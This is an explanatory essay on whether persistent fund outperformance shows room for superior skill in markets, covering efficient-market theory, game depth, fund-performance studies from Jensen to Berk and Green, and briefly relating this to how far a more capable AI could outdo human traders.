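# Persistent outperformance in financial markets and what it shows about the room for superior skill

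## Skill, headroom and the efficient market

To beat the market is to earn more than an investor would by simply holding a slice of everything in it. The usual yardstick is an index, a published average of many share prices; the S&P 500, for example, follows about 500 of the largest American companies. An index fund copies an index cheaply. An active fund pays managers to choose investments in the hope of doing better, and most of these funds do worse. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, found that 67% of active funds holding large American companies fell behind the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, after 79% in the whole of 2025. A losing majority is the normal result, though 2025 was worse than most years. In a 25-year record, according to Indexology Blog's *Measuring the Managers* (2026), a majority of such funds came out ahead in only three years. Fees do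 not account for all of the shortfall either: S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* has 67% of large-company accounts run for institutions trailing in 2025 before fees. (All these counts come from the company that publishes the index.)

The Medallion Fund, which the American firm Renaissance Technologies runs mostly for its own employees, averaged 66% a year before fees over three decades, according to The Economist's *How Jim Simons became the most successful investor of all time*. That figure is probably a simple average of yearly returns rather than a compound rate, as Guo and Liu (2024) worked out in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*.

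These two facts point to opposite conclusions about how much extra skill helps in a contest among capable rivals. It may help little, since thousands of well-paid professionals cannot beat a market index, but one firm's ability to beat the index by that much for that long suggests it could help a great deal. The question matters outside finance too, because people use markets as evidence about how far a more capable AI system could outdo humans in other strategic contests.

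### Headroom and depth

Headroom is the distance between the best performance now achieved at a task and the best possible performance. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of doubts about the argument that AI threatens human survival, Grace (2022) uses the word to ask how far machines could surpass people. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because a careful adult already plays it perfectly and no machine can win more often within the rules. Mental arithmetic had plenty of headroom because people can hold only a few digits in mind at once. Anyone who thought about that limit before calculators existed could have guessed how far a machine would surpass people.

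A task can also lack headroom because it is too hard. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow until any forecast fails, however skilled the forecaster. Competitive tasks are hard to classify because a slightly better player keeps winning however good both sides become, which looks like endless headroom, but the prize stays the same size. Grace therefore concludes that AI could probably beat people at a zero-sum contest but would gain no more from it than people did.

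Depth, a related idea, is the number of distinguishable levels of skill in a game, where players at each level reliably beat those at the level below. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, trace the idea to William Robertie, a backgammon champion who in 1980 counted as one level any gap at which the better player wins 70 to 75% of the time. Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015), in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, use a lower threshold, defining a game's depth as the length of the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. They estimate a depth of about 40 for Go, 16 for chess, 8 for checkers, 4 for backgammon and 1 or 2 for poker.

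The poker figure is suspicious, since poker plainly takes a lot of skill. A blog post, *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, locates the trouble with two invented variants of chess:

- In deca-chess, two players play ten games and whoever wins more of them wins the match.
- In coin-chess, they toss a three-sided coin. One side hands the win to the first player, another hands it to the second, and only the third leads to a game of chess, whose winner takes all.

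Neither variant calls for any knowledge or strategy that chess does not, but repetition gives deca-chess much more measured depth than chess, and luck gives coin-chess much less. Ignoring draws, a player one level above the opponent at ordinary chess wins 60% of single games. The same player wins about 73% of deca-chess matches, if a coin toss settles 5–5 ties, but only about 53% at coin-chess. Conversely, a player who wins 54% of ordinary chess games is a full level above the opponent at deca-chess, whereas a one-level lead at coin-chess requires winning 80% of ordinary games. On the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess, deca-chess therefore has about two and a half times as many levels as chess, and coin-chess has fewer than a third as many.

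The post proposes fixing this by measuring depth in units of effort, meaning the number of times the gap between a player's half-hearted and best play would fit between the worst player and the best. Commenters pointed out that a contest over who is tallest would still be rated enormously deep.

Jerdee and Newman take the statistical route and give luck and depth separate terms. If *d* is the gap between two players' skill scores, the better one wins with probability

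α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−βd)).

The first parameter, α, is the share of contests decided by pure chance, which is two thirds in coin-chess. The second, β, sets how steeply the chance of winning rises with a gap in skill. Deciding a contest over ten games instead of one makes the curve steeper, but β also depends on who competes. A tournament open only to international masters spans few levels of skill, however many levels lie below them. Jerdee and Newman define a level as the gap that gives the better player a 73% chance of winning. They measured a β of only 1.17 even among ordinary users of a chess website in 2016, which puts a typical pair of players little more than one level apart.

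A table of results can make a deep game look shallow if luck plays a large part or the players are close in skill. It also doesn't directly measure headroom, which is the room for skill above the best existing player. Depth counts only the levels of skill among existing players.

### The efficient-market hypothesis

Economists have a theory of why markets in particular might leave so little to win. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. The economist John Cochrane describes the mechanism in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*. If traders find a signal that a share will be worth more later, they buy the share, which raises its price until it reaches the level the signal justifies. The next person who finds the signal can't profit from it. An efficient market by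 this definition can still crash, as long as nobody could have predicted the crash.

The efficient market hypothesis has three forms, which differ in how much information prices reflect. In the weak form, prices reflect all the information in past prices, so nobody can expect to profit from studying charts. The semi-strong form adds all other public information, such as earnings announcements. The strong form adds private information, so even a company's executives could not expect to profit from what they know.

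Fama's mathematical version is a "fair game". Let Φ be the information in question, *r* the return on a share over the next period, and *r\** the return that investors normally require for bearing that share's risk. Then

E(r − r\* | Φ) = 0.

The expected excess return given Φ is zero, and so is the expected excess profit of any trading rule that uses only Φ. To test this, the tester must choose a value for *r\**, so a rule may seem to beat the market only because the tester set *r\** too low.

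Fama never expected the efficient market hypothesis to be literally true, and called it an "extreme null hypothesis", a benchmark for finding where markets are not efficient. In 1970 Fama saw no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and limited evidence against the strong form. Later evidence has gone against the strong form. Cochrane notes that prices usually jump when inside information comes out, which they would not do if they already reflected it.

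The three forms of market efficiency differ in the information they cover. Barucca and Morone (2025) observe in *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency* that none of the forms distinguishes between traders, even though one person can extract more than another from the same public accounts. Fama allowed for this difference by calling a market inefficient if some investors consistently evaluate the available information more accurately than prices reflect it. A market could therefore be efficient relative to almost all investors and still be beatable by a more skilled one.

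### How to measure a fund

An invented example, the Larch Fund, helps explain the standard measures of investment skill. The fund manages $200 million in large American shares. In an average year it earns 11%, an index of such shares earns 8%, and short-term government debt, used as the risk-free rate, earns 3%. Larch's holdings tend to rise and fall one for one with the index, so the index is a fair benchmark, meaning a passive investment of equal risk.

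Alpha is the return above what a benchmark of equal risk would have earned. Larch has a gross alpha of 3 percentage points and a net alpha of 2 points after its 1% fee. The benchmark must have equal risk because taking more risk can raise average returns without any skill. For example, a manager who borrowed at 3% to hold one and a half times as much of the index would earn 10.5% in an average year with an alpha of zero.

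Value added is gross alpha multiplied by the money managed, which gives the dollars that the manager takes from the market. Larch's value added is $6 million a year, of which $2 million goes in fees. Larch probably could not earn the same gross alpha on $20 billion, because large orders push prices against whoever places them, an effect known as price impact. A strategy's capacity is the amount of money it can use before price impact removes its profit. If Larch's alpha is real, its business is arbitrage in the broad sense, meaning trading that profits from a wrong price and so helps to correct it.

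Volatility is the typical size of the swings around the average return (strictly, the standard deviation). Suppose it is 15 points a year for the index, 17 for Larch and 8 for Larch's alpha. The Sharpe ratio divides the return above the risk-free rate by the volatility of that return. After fees, Larch's Sharpe ratio is 7/17, or 0.41, and the index's is 5/15, or 0.33. The information ratio divides alpha by the volatility of alpha, so Larch's is 2/8, or 0.25.

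An information ratio converts into levels of a game. If Larch's alpha follows a bell curve, a ratio of 0.25 means that the fund beats the index in about 60 years out of 100, which puts it one level above the index by the rule of Cauwet and colleagues. Over ten-year stretches, good and bad luck partly cancel, as in deca-chess, and the same fund wins about 79% of the time. A rival with the same 2-point alpha but swings of only 1 point around it would win in about 98% of single years. Making thousands of small independent bets reduces the swings, so a firm that does this can look many levels better than a stock-picker who makes thirty large bets, even if each bet takes no more insight.

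Persistence is the tendency of those who did well in one period to do well in the next. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* tracked how many of the large-company funds that ranked in the top half in 2021 stayed there in each of the following four years. If rank were pure chance, half would drop out every year and 6.25% would remain, but only 4.5% did. From 2023 to 2025, however, 49% stayed in the top half, compared with the 25% expected by chance, so the result depends a good deal on the period measured.

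### Two readings of the record

On the shallow reading, competition has removed nearly every predictable error from prices, so today's professionals already perform close to the best possible level and extra skill would earn little. On this view, exceptional records come from luck or from some special position in the market.

If markets leave much room for superior skill, professional investors may still get similar results because they trade against one another at prices that already reflect their rivals' work. The Medallion fund's record shows that much more skilful trading is possible, though nobody knows how much further skill could improve.

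The two readings differ least about ordinary professional managers. On both, most active funds should trail the index, because managers as a group cannot all be above average and they charge fees. On the shallow reading, the funds' rankings should also change more or less at random, but on the deep reading managers should differ in skill, though the differences may be too small to detect among closely matched managers over a few years of noisy returns.

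The difference is sharper for retail traders, who trade their own money. If prices are already about right, amateurs get a fair price whoever is selling, and should lose only the costs of trading. If there is a lot of room for superior skill, they are often dealing with someone better informed about where the price will go next, and should lose more than their costs, year after year, to the same kinds of trader.

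If the shallow reading is right, the best firms should be rare and unremarkable. There should be about as many long winning runs as luck would produce, plus some businesses with an advantage such as faster connections or cheaper execution. If the deep reading is right, a few firms should win steadily, with high information ratios, for as long as they stay ahead of their imitators.

The two readings differ most on how well a machine more capable than any present trader would do. If the game is shallow, the machine would earn roughly what the best firms earn now, because the remaining price movements come from news that nobody could foresee. If it is deep, the machine would find usable patterns in what today's traders take for noise, and would beat the best firms much as they beat everyone else. The second possibility is at least coherent, since *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the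 Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Weinberger, 2026) proves that a message can look random to a receiver with limited computing power and be perfectly intelligible to a stronger one. Whether market prices contain many such messages is an empirical question.

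## Telling skill from luck in fund records

Mutual funds publish their returns, which gives economists decades of records to search for skill. Skill is hard to tell from luck in these records because, among thousands of managers, some would have excellent results even if they all picked shares at random.

Cochrane explains in teaching notes that over *T* years, luck typically moves a fund's average return by its yearly volatility divided by √*T*. The invented Larch Fund's alpha has a yearly volatility of 8 points, so its 16-year average can easily be 8/√16 = 2 points too high or too low. Larch's true net alpha is only 2 points, so one such record proves little. But if the averages of many funds differ by more than luck can explain, some managers must be better than others.

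### Alpha from a regression

Early studies of mutual funds mostly ranked them against one another, which cannot show whether even the best are any good. Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, set an absolute standard. It rests on the capital asset pricing model, a theory in which investors earn extra return only for risk that they cannot remove by spreading their money. A number called beta measures that risk: a portfolio with a beta of 0.8 tends to move 0.8% when the market moves 1%. For each fund, Jensen fitted the line

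fund's return − risk-free rate = alpha + beta × (market's return − risk-free rate) + error,

where the error averages zero. A mix of the index and government debt with the same beta serves as the benchmark of equal risk, so alpha is the manager's own contribution. It includes gains from timing the market as well as from choosing shares, since a manager who takes more risk ahead of rising markets ends up with a lower estimated beta and a higher alpha.

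Jensen applied this method to 115 funds, using 10 to 20 yearly returns for each. Their average beta was 0.84, so comparing their raw returns with an index would have penalised them for taking less market risk. Even after adjusting for this, the average alpha was −1.1% a year after expenses, and alpha was negative for 76 of the funds. Adding back management expenses raised the average to −0.4%. For 1955 to 1964, when Jensen had actual expense figures for every year, it was −0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

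To judge single funds, Jensen calculated a t-statistic for each by dividing its alpha by its standard error, the typical size of the error that luck introduces. By convention, a t-statistic above about 2 is too large to attribute to luck. Fourteen funds had alphas significantly below zero, and only three had alphas significantly above it. Even if none of the 115 funds had skill, five or six should have passed the threshold for a significantly positive alpha by luck. The best fund beat its benchmark by 5.8% a year over 14 years, but its t-statistic was only 2.03.

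Jensen's sample probably made fund performance look better than it was. He included only funds with complete figures for 1955 to 1964, which left out any that closed during the decade. Companies tend to close their worst funds, so the survivors have a better average record than the industry as a whole. This distortion is called survivorship bias.

### Sorting funds on past returns

Another way to look for skill is to buy last year's best-performing funds and see whether they do well again. Carhart (1997) tested this in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, using a database built to avoid survivorship bias. It covered 1,892 American share funds from 1962 to 1993, including 582 that had stopped operating by the end. Those 582 had been smaller, with average assets of $47 million against $269 million for the survivors, and had charged more.

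On 1 January each year, Carhart sorted the funds into ten groups by their return over the previous year and held each group for a year. The top group went on to beat the bottom group by about 8 percentage points a year. By Jensen's method, the top group had an alpha of 2.6% a year and the bottom group −5.4%. This looks like strong evidence that the winners had skill and that the losers did worse than a lack of skill would explain.

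Carhart then added three benchmarks to the market: the differences in return between small and large companies, between "value" shares (cheap relative to the company's accounting worth) and expensive "growth" shares, and between the past year's best- and worst-performing shares. He included the third, known as momentum, because Jegadeesh and Titman had shown in 1993 that rising shares tend to keep rising for about a year. A mechanical rule can follow any of these patterns, so a manager who merely benefits from one has shown no skill at choosing individual shares.

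The four benchmarks accounted for 4.6 points of the 8-point gap between winners and losers, differences in expenses for 0.7 and trading costs for 1. Nearly all the rest came from the worst tenth of funds, which did worse than their high costs could explain. The gap between the best tenth and the second-worst tenth was 5.4 points, of which only 0.1 remained unexplained.

Some funds happened to hold many of the year's best-performing shares, kept them, and earned the extra return that such shares produce for another year. After that, the advantage was mostly gone. More than 80% of the funds in the top tenth dropped out each year, compared with the 90% expected by chance. Most of the winning funds had not been following a momentum strategy, and those that seemed to be pursuing one lost the gains to expenses and trading costs.

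Carhart found weaker evidence of skill by ranking funds on three years of alpha, measured against all four benchmarks, instead of one year of returns. In the next period, 17% of the top tenth stayed there, compared with 10% expected by chance. The top tenth's later alpha after costs was about zero, so these funds seem to have earned back their expenses, which most funds did not. Even this result could come from a flaw in the benchmarks, because Carhart used the same model to rank the funds and to evaluate them afterwards. An error in the model would inflate the same funds' alpha both times.

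Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, reproduced Carhart's finding of one-year persistence for 1963 to 1993 but found no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018, partly because the styles that past winners favoured earned less.

### Shared styles in the persistence scorecard

In their persistence scorecard for year-end 2025, Ganti and colleagues report that none of the 505 American share funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there for the next four years. If rank were pure chance, each fund would have a 1/4 probability of staying in the top quarter each year, so the expected number remaining would be 505 × (1/4)⁴, or about two. The probability that none remained would then be about one in seven.

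The other counts are large enough to tell more:

| Funds tracked | Number at start | Kept their rank every year | Chance predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All share funds, top half, 2021–25 | 1,010 | 7.9% (80 funds) | 6.25% (63 funds) |
| Large-company funds, top half, 2021–25 | 334 | 4.5% (15 funds) | 6.25% (21 funds) |
| Large-company funds, top half, 2023–25 | 338 | 49% (167 funds) | 25% (about 85 funds) |
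| Large-company funds, top quarter, 2023–25 | 173 | 29% (50 funds) | 6.25% (11 funds) |

Ganti and colleagues take the 4.5% as evidence that success tends to come from luck rather than skill, but luck alone would have produced 6.25%. By the same reasoning, the 49% would be evidence of a great deal of skill, even though the two periods overlap and many of the same managers worked in both.

A likelier explanation is that funds do not succeed or fail independently. Suppose that half of all large-company funds hold growth shares and half hold value shares, that no manager has any skill, and that whichever style does better in a year fills the top half of the table. All of the first year's winners stay in the top half for three years if the same style keeps leading, and none do if the lead changes. Averaged over many three-year periods, 25% of winners still keep their place, as the simple calculation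 predicts, but in any single period the figure is either 0% or 100%. One period's results for hundreds of funds therefore provide about as much evidence as a couple of coin tosses.

Real funds are less uniform than that, but their rankings do show long runs and abrupt reversals. The S&P 500 beat the indexes of medium-sized and small companies in the three years to 2025, which probably helped funds holding the very largest companies stay on top throughout. Many of those funds had been doing badly just before. Of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter over 2020–22, 49% were in the top quarter over 2023–25, compared with only 6% of the earlier top quarter. The reversal was even sharper among small-company funds, and a change in managers' abilities does not explain it. Of the top quarter for 2016–20, 58% fell to the bottom quarter for 2021–25, and none of the earlier bottom quarter stayed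 there.

Investment style also affects how many funds lose to the index. The percentage of large-company funds that did so fell from 79% in 2025 to 67% in the first half of 2026, but this need not mean that managers got better at choosing shares. Ganti and colleagues point out that conditions had become easier. The S&P 500 rose 10% in those six months, while shares in medium-sized companies rose 17% and those in small companies 24%, so a large-company manager could gain on the index by holding a few smaller companies.

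Closures complicate the comparison over longer periods. Ganti and colleagues assume that 50% of the winners in one five-year period would win again in the next by chance. But they count a fund as a failure if it merged, closed or changed its style, as a quarter of the large-company winners of 2016–20 did. Only 40% of all the winners repeated. Among funds still operating in the same category, 53% of the earlier winners and 42% of the earlier losers won in the second period. This difference suggests mild persistence, but leaving out the missing funds reintroduces survivorship bias. Across all American share funds, 23% of the bottom quarter merged or closed within five years, compared with 10% of the top quarter.

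Comparing each fund with similar funds should remove some of the effect of style. Mateus, Mateus and Todorovic adjust alphas for a fund's peer group as well as its benchmark, and find that the winners stay ahead for 36 months. This does not contradict Choi and Zhao, because they ranked funds on raw returns. It suggests that changes in style can hide real differences between managers as well as create the appearance of them.

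### Simulating a world without skill

*Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) describes a further weakness of persistence tests. Ranking funds on a short stretch of returns sorts them largely by luck, so past winners may fail to repeat even if many managers are skilled. Fama and French instead used the whole histories of 3,156 American share funds, excluding index funds, from January 1984 to September 2006. They compared the real records with simulated ones in which they had set every alpha to zero.

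A fund entered the sample only once it held $5 million in 2006 dollars. Companies often start funds with their own cash and open only the successful ones to the public, so the early returns that reach the databases are biased upward. The size minimum excludes most of these returns.

The simulation, a technique called the bootstrap, works as follows:

1. Estimate each fund's alpha and subtract it from the fund's monthly returns. Every fund now has an alpha of exactly zero but keeps its own ups and downs.
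2. Draw 273 months at random from the 273 in the period, allowing repeats. Use the same months for every fund, so that funds which tend to rise and fall together still do.
3. Estimate alphas and t-statistics again from the reshuffled months. Any alpha that appears is luck.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and compare the spread of t-statistics with the spread among the real funds.

An alpha of zero after expenses means that a manager has just enough skill to cover costs. Most real managers fell short of that. The median fund had a t-statistic of −0.62, compared with about zero in the simulations, and only roughly the top 3% of real funds did as well as their simulated counterparts. When the benchmarks included momentum, even those top funds did worse than their simulated counterparts.

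Before expenses, the t-statistics of real funds were more spread out at both ends than luck could explain. The top 5% of funds had t-statistics above 2.04 and the bottom 5% had t-statistics below −2.19, while luck alone would have put those cutoffs at 1.68 and −1.71. Some managers therefore added to returns and others reduced them. The two groups roughly cancelled out, since the gross alpha on all the money in the funds combined was close to zero. Fama and French expected something like this because all investors together hold the market, so one active investor's gross alpha comes at the expense of another's.

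They then added skill to the simulation to estimate how much would reproduce the real funds' results. They drew each simulated fund's true gross alpha from a bell curve centred on zero and tried wider and wider curves. The best match had a standard deviation of 1.25% a year, which implies that about one manager in six has a true gross alpha above 1.25% and about one in forty has more than 2.5%. Accepting a 20% chance of error at each end gave a range of 0.75% to 1.75% for the standard deviation. For funds above $250 million, the best match at the successful end was only about 0.75%.

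These differences in skill are small compared with the noise. The average standard error of a fund's alpha was 3.4% a year. If skill and luck are both normally distributed with these standard deviations, skill accounts for 1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²), or 12%, of the variation in measured gross alphas. A fund with a measured gross alpha of 5% then has an expected true alpha of 0.6%. Fama and French similarly concluded that most funds near the 90th percentile after expenses probably had a true net alpha below zero, even though those funds had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their whole histories.

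Kosowski and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion using a bootstrap in 2006. They studied 1975 to 2002, included only funds that lasted more than 60 months, and measured returns after expenses. The t-statistic at the 95th percentile of real funds exceeded the simulated one in more than 99% of runs, which suggests that many of the best managers more than covered their costs.

Fama and French worked out why the two studies disagreed. Kosowski and colleagues had reshuffled each fund separately, so their simulated funds did not share good and bad luck as fully as real funds with similar styles do. This made extreme results too rare in the simulations, so the real winners looked too good to be explained by luck. When Fama and French drew the same months for every fund, the 99% figure fell to 82%. It fell further to 68% when they included shorter-lived funds, which reduces survivorship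 bias, and to 24% when they also changed the period to 1984–2006.

The last drop suggests that skill was easier to find in earlier decades. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) found the same decline with a different method. After adjusting for the number of funds that would show a significant alpha by luck alone, it estimated that a significant proportion of funds had positive net alphas before 1996 but almost none did by 2006. Fama and French suggest that the skilled managers may have lost their advantage, left for better-paid work in hedge funds, or become harder to detect among many mediocre newcomers. Poorer data from the early years could also explain the decline.

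### How many years a test needs

If a manager's alpha is constant, its t-statistic is roughly the information ratio multiplied by √*T*, where *T* is the number of years. Reaching a t-statistic of 2 therefore takes (2 / information ratio)² years, which is 16 years at a ratio of 0.5 and 100 years at 0.2. Larch, with a ratio of 0.25, needs 64 years.

Even then the manager has only an even chance of passing the test, because luck pushes the measured t-statistic below its expected value as often as above it. An 80% chance of passing requires an expected value of about 2.84, which doubles the wait:

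| Information ratio | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 202 |
| 0.25 (Larch) | 64 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

These figures apply to someone who tests a single fund chosen in advance. Anyone who searches thousands of funds for the best record needs a stricter threshold. Among 3,156 funds with zero alpha, about 70 should have t-statistics above 2 by luck. Raising the threshold to 4 would exclude nearly all of these, but a manager with an information ratio of 0.5 would take 64 years to reach it. The average fund in Fama and French's sample had a little over nine years of data.

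### Testing the bootstrap

Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, checked how often the two bootstrap tests give the right answer. They built artificial fund industries in which they knew which funds were skilled. They took the returns of real funds, removed every alpha, and then gave a chosen share of the funds a chosen information ratio. They reshuffled the months and deleted some to imitate the short histories of many real funds. Then they ran both tests, which look for evidence that at least one fund is skilled.

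The method of Kosowski and colleagues too often indicates skill when no fund has any. At a threshold meant to produce false positives 5% of the time, it produced them 8.5% to 23% of the time in data modelled on 1984 to 1988. In data modelled on 1984 to 2018, the rate reached about 40% at a threshold meant to allow 10%.

Fama and French's method had the opposite fault of missing real skill. When 5% of the funds had an information ratio of 0.75 over five years, the test detected skill in at most 15% of cases, even at a threshold that allowed false alarms 10% of the time. Harvey and Liu trace part of the problem to funds with short histories. A fund with 23 months of returns may end up with as few as 11 in a reshuffled sample, and a regression on so few months can produce a very large t-statistic by chance. These extreme results made the simulated funds look luckier than real funds could be,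 which set the bar for detecting skill too high.

Requiring at least 60 months of data fixed that fault but raised the detection rate only to 22%. In the easiest case that Harvey and Liu tried, where 10% of funds had an information ratio of 1, the repaired test's detection rate reached 66%. They also devised a version that keeps most short-lived funds and discards implausible simulated t-statistics. The remaining weakness comes from the data, because when 95% of the funds were unskilled, the luckiest unskilled fund typically had a higher measured alpha than the best skilled one. In the real records, Harvey and Liu's repaired methods point to an amount of skill between the estimates of the two earlier studies.

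Their criticism also implies that Fama and French may have underestimated how widely skill varies. If the simulated extremes were too wide before any skill was added, Fama and French matched the real funds by adding less skill than they should have, and the true standard deviation is probably somewhat above their estimate of 1.25%.

### What fund records can rule out

Even weak tests can limit how many funds have large, steady skill, because such skill is easy to detect. A fund with an information ratio of 2 should have a t-statistic of about 6 after nine years. Before expenses, only 1% of the funds in Fama and French's sample had a t-statistic above about 3, so at most about 30 of the 3,156 funds could have been that good for that long, and the real number was probably far smaller. Large alphas must also be rare. Even if true gross alpha had a standard deviation of 1.75% a year across funds,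 the top of Fama and French's range, only about seven of the funds would have a true gross alpha above 5% a year.

Modest skill could be much more common and still go undetected. A manager one standard deviation above average has a true gross alpha of 1.25%, which, with a standard error of 3.4%, gives an expected t-statistic of 0.37. Raising it to 2 would require a record about thirty times as long. The tests would also miss a single extraordinary fund, because they compare percentiles, and one fund in 3,156 barely changes even the 99th. The data also exclude traders who never ran a mutual fund.

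This makes fund records a poor guide to headroom. They show that few mutual fund managers are far better than their rivals, which is consistent with both the shallow and the deep reading of markets. They also include no trader known to be much more capable than the rest. They may even understate the skill of the managers they cover, because alpha is a percentage, and a good manager who attracts more money may earn a smaller percentage on a much larger sum.

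## Why skilled managers can leave investors no gain

The average active investor would fail to beat the market even if every active investor were brilliant. Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, showed this with simple addition. He counted as passive anyone who holds every share in proportion to its total market value, and everyone else as active. Suppose that passive investors own 40% of the market, active investors own 60%, and the market returns 8% in a year. Passive investors earn 8% before costs, since each of them holds a miniature copy of the market. Then

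0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × active return = 8%,

so active investors must also earn 8% on average. They pay more for research and trading, which leaves them behind after costs.

Active investors on average fail to beat the market whatever their level of skill, just as chess players in a tournament average half a point per game whether they are beginners or grandmasters. The average result is therefore no evidence that active investors lack skill or differ little in skill.

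Sharpe's active group is also much wider than the fund industry. Pedersen (2018) points out in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* that it includes private investors buying fashionable shares and pension funds hedging their obligations. Professional managers could beat the market as a group if these other investors trailed it.

### When index funds have to trade

Pedersen's main correction is that passive investors have to trade to keep holding the whole market. Sharpe's arithmetic works for a fixed set of shares over a single period, but companies issue new shares, buy back old ones, and enter and leave indexes. An investor who bought every listed American share in 1926 and then did nothing would have owned only about 60% of the market ten years later.

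These trades tend to go badly for passive investors. When companies first sell shares to the public, for example, a passive fund that takes part requests the same fraction of every offering, while informed investors apply only for the underpriced ones. The passive fund gets all the shares it requests only when they are a poor buy. Underpriced offerings attract too many buyers, so the fund gets fewer shares than it wants and must buy the rest later at a higher price.

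Pedersen estimates the cost by multiplying new listings, about 1.2% of the market a year, by a typical underpricing of 15%, which gives 0.18 percentage points a year. Changes to indexes cost more. Shares joining the S&P 500 have risen by an average of 8.8% between the announcement and the day they join, and shares leaving it have fallen by 15.1%. In a 2011 study, Antti Petajisto estimated the resulting cost at 0.21 to 0.28 percentage points a year or more. An index fund can match its index perfectly and still bear this cost, because the index adds shares at high prices and drops them at low ones.

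Active investors gain what passive investors lose, so as a group they can beat the market before costs. CFA Institute's *From Sharpe to Pedersen* (2025) concludes from this that active management is not a zero-sum game. But the gain is a few tenths of a percentage point, which is less than most active funds charge, and Pedersen, a principal at the investment firm AQR, accepts that fees may well exceed it.

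### How money follows skill

Sharpe's arithmetic allows some managers to be much better than others. Berk and Green (2004) showed in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* that the weak persistence of fund returns does not imply that managers hardly differ, because good managers need not keep outperforming.

In their model, managers differ in the gross alpha they would earn on the first dollar they invest. Nobody knows this number, not even the manager, so everyone estimates it from the fund's record. Gross alpha falls as the fund grows, because larger orders have more price impact and the manager's attention gets spread too thin. If it falls in a straight line, then

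expected net alpha = *a* − *bq* − *f*,

where *a* is the estimated first-dollar alpha, *q* is the size of the fund, *b* is the rate at which size erodes returns and *f* is the fee. Investors put money into any fund with an expected net alpha above zero and take it out of any fund below zero. Each inflow makes the fund larger and lowers its alpha. Money stops moving when expected net alpha is zero, which happens at a size of (*a* − *f*)/*b*.

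Take two invented funds, Ash and Birch, which both charge 1%. Ash's manager has a first-dollar alpha of 4% and Birch's has 2%. Both lose 0.1 points of gross alpha for every $100 million they manage. As money arrives, Ash's figures change as follows:

| Size of Ash | Gross alpha | Net alpha | Value added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3% | 2% | $30 million |
| $2 billion | 2% | 1% | $40 million |
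| $3 billion | 1% | 0% | $30 million |
| $4 billion | 0% | −1% | $0 |

Ash stops growing at $3 billion and Birch at $1 billion. Both funds then have a gross alpha of 1% and a net alpha of zero, so investors can't tell from their returns that one manager is better. But Ash takes $30 million a year from the market and Birch takes $10 million, all of which the managers keep as fees.

The table also shows that Ash is actively investing too much money, since its value added peaks at $2 billion. In Berk and Green's model, managers can put the surplus into an index. If Ash actively invests only $2 billion, it adds $40 million a year, enough to cover a 1% fee on $4 billion. Investors therefore keep adding money until the fund reaches $4 billion, half of it indexed. Birch is already at the size where its value added peaks. Ash's manager, who is twice as good as Birch's on the first dollar, now adds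 four times as much value as Birch's.

Raising the fee to 2% would not help Ash, because the fund would attract $2 billion instead of $4 billion and still collect $40 million in fees. Its gross alpha would double, but only because gross alpha ends up equal to the fee the manager chooses. A high gross alpha may therefore reflect a high fee on a small fund rather than unusual talent.

Investors revise their estimate of *a* after each year's results. Suppose Birch beats its benchmark by 12 points after fees in its first year. At the rate of learning Berk and Green assume, investors would raise their estimate of its first-dollar alpha by about 1 point, and the fund would grow from $1 billion to about $2.2 billion, of which it would actively invest about $1.5 billion. Existing investors receive the extra 12 points, but anyone who joins afterwards can expect only the benchmark return. The same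 result in the tenth year would raise the estimate by little more than half a point, because investors would already have nine years of results.

Returns fail to persist in this model because investors chase them. An ordinary share stops being a bargain when its price rises. A mutual fund issues new shares at the value of its holdings, so its price cannot rise to reflect the manager's talent. The fund's size changes instead.

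Berk and Green then chose an average and a spread of skill that made their model roughly reproduce how many real funds survive and how strongly investors respond to returns. With these values, managers' first-dollar alpha averages 6.5% a year, and about 80% of managers can beat a 1.5% fee on their first dollar.

That estimate is reliable only if investors respond sensibly. If they stay in a fund out of habit or buy it because of an advertisement, their behaviour wrongly counts as evidence of skill in the model. The model also fits poorly with Carhart's worst tenth of funds, which kept underperforming by more than their costs could explain, because under the model their investors should have left.

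Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, finds that Berk and Green's model incorrectly accounts for changes in a fund's size caused by gains and losses on its investments. The error affects how the model handles flows over time, but probably not the basic point that inflows can eliminate a good fund's advantage. In Farnsworth's alternative model, investors judge managers against their peers as well as a benchmark.

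### Measuring skill in dollars

If a skilled manager's returns shrink as the fund grows, a measure of skill has to include the fund's size. Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*, therefore used value added, which is gross alpha times the money managed. This equals the fees the fund collects plus what it gains for its investors, or minus what it loses for them. An unskilled manager who charges high fees has a value added of zero, because the investors lose as much as the fund collects in fees.

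Peter Lynch's record at Fidelity's Magellan fund is an example. In his first five years, Lynch earned a gross alpha of 2% a month on about $40 million. In his last five, he earned only 0.2% a month, but on assets that grew to more than $10 billion. His value added, which is gross alpha multiplied by assets, rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million. Alpha alone would make it seem that he had lost nearly all of an early advantage or had been lucky at the start.

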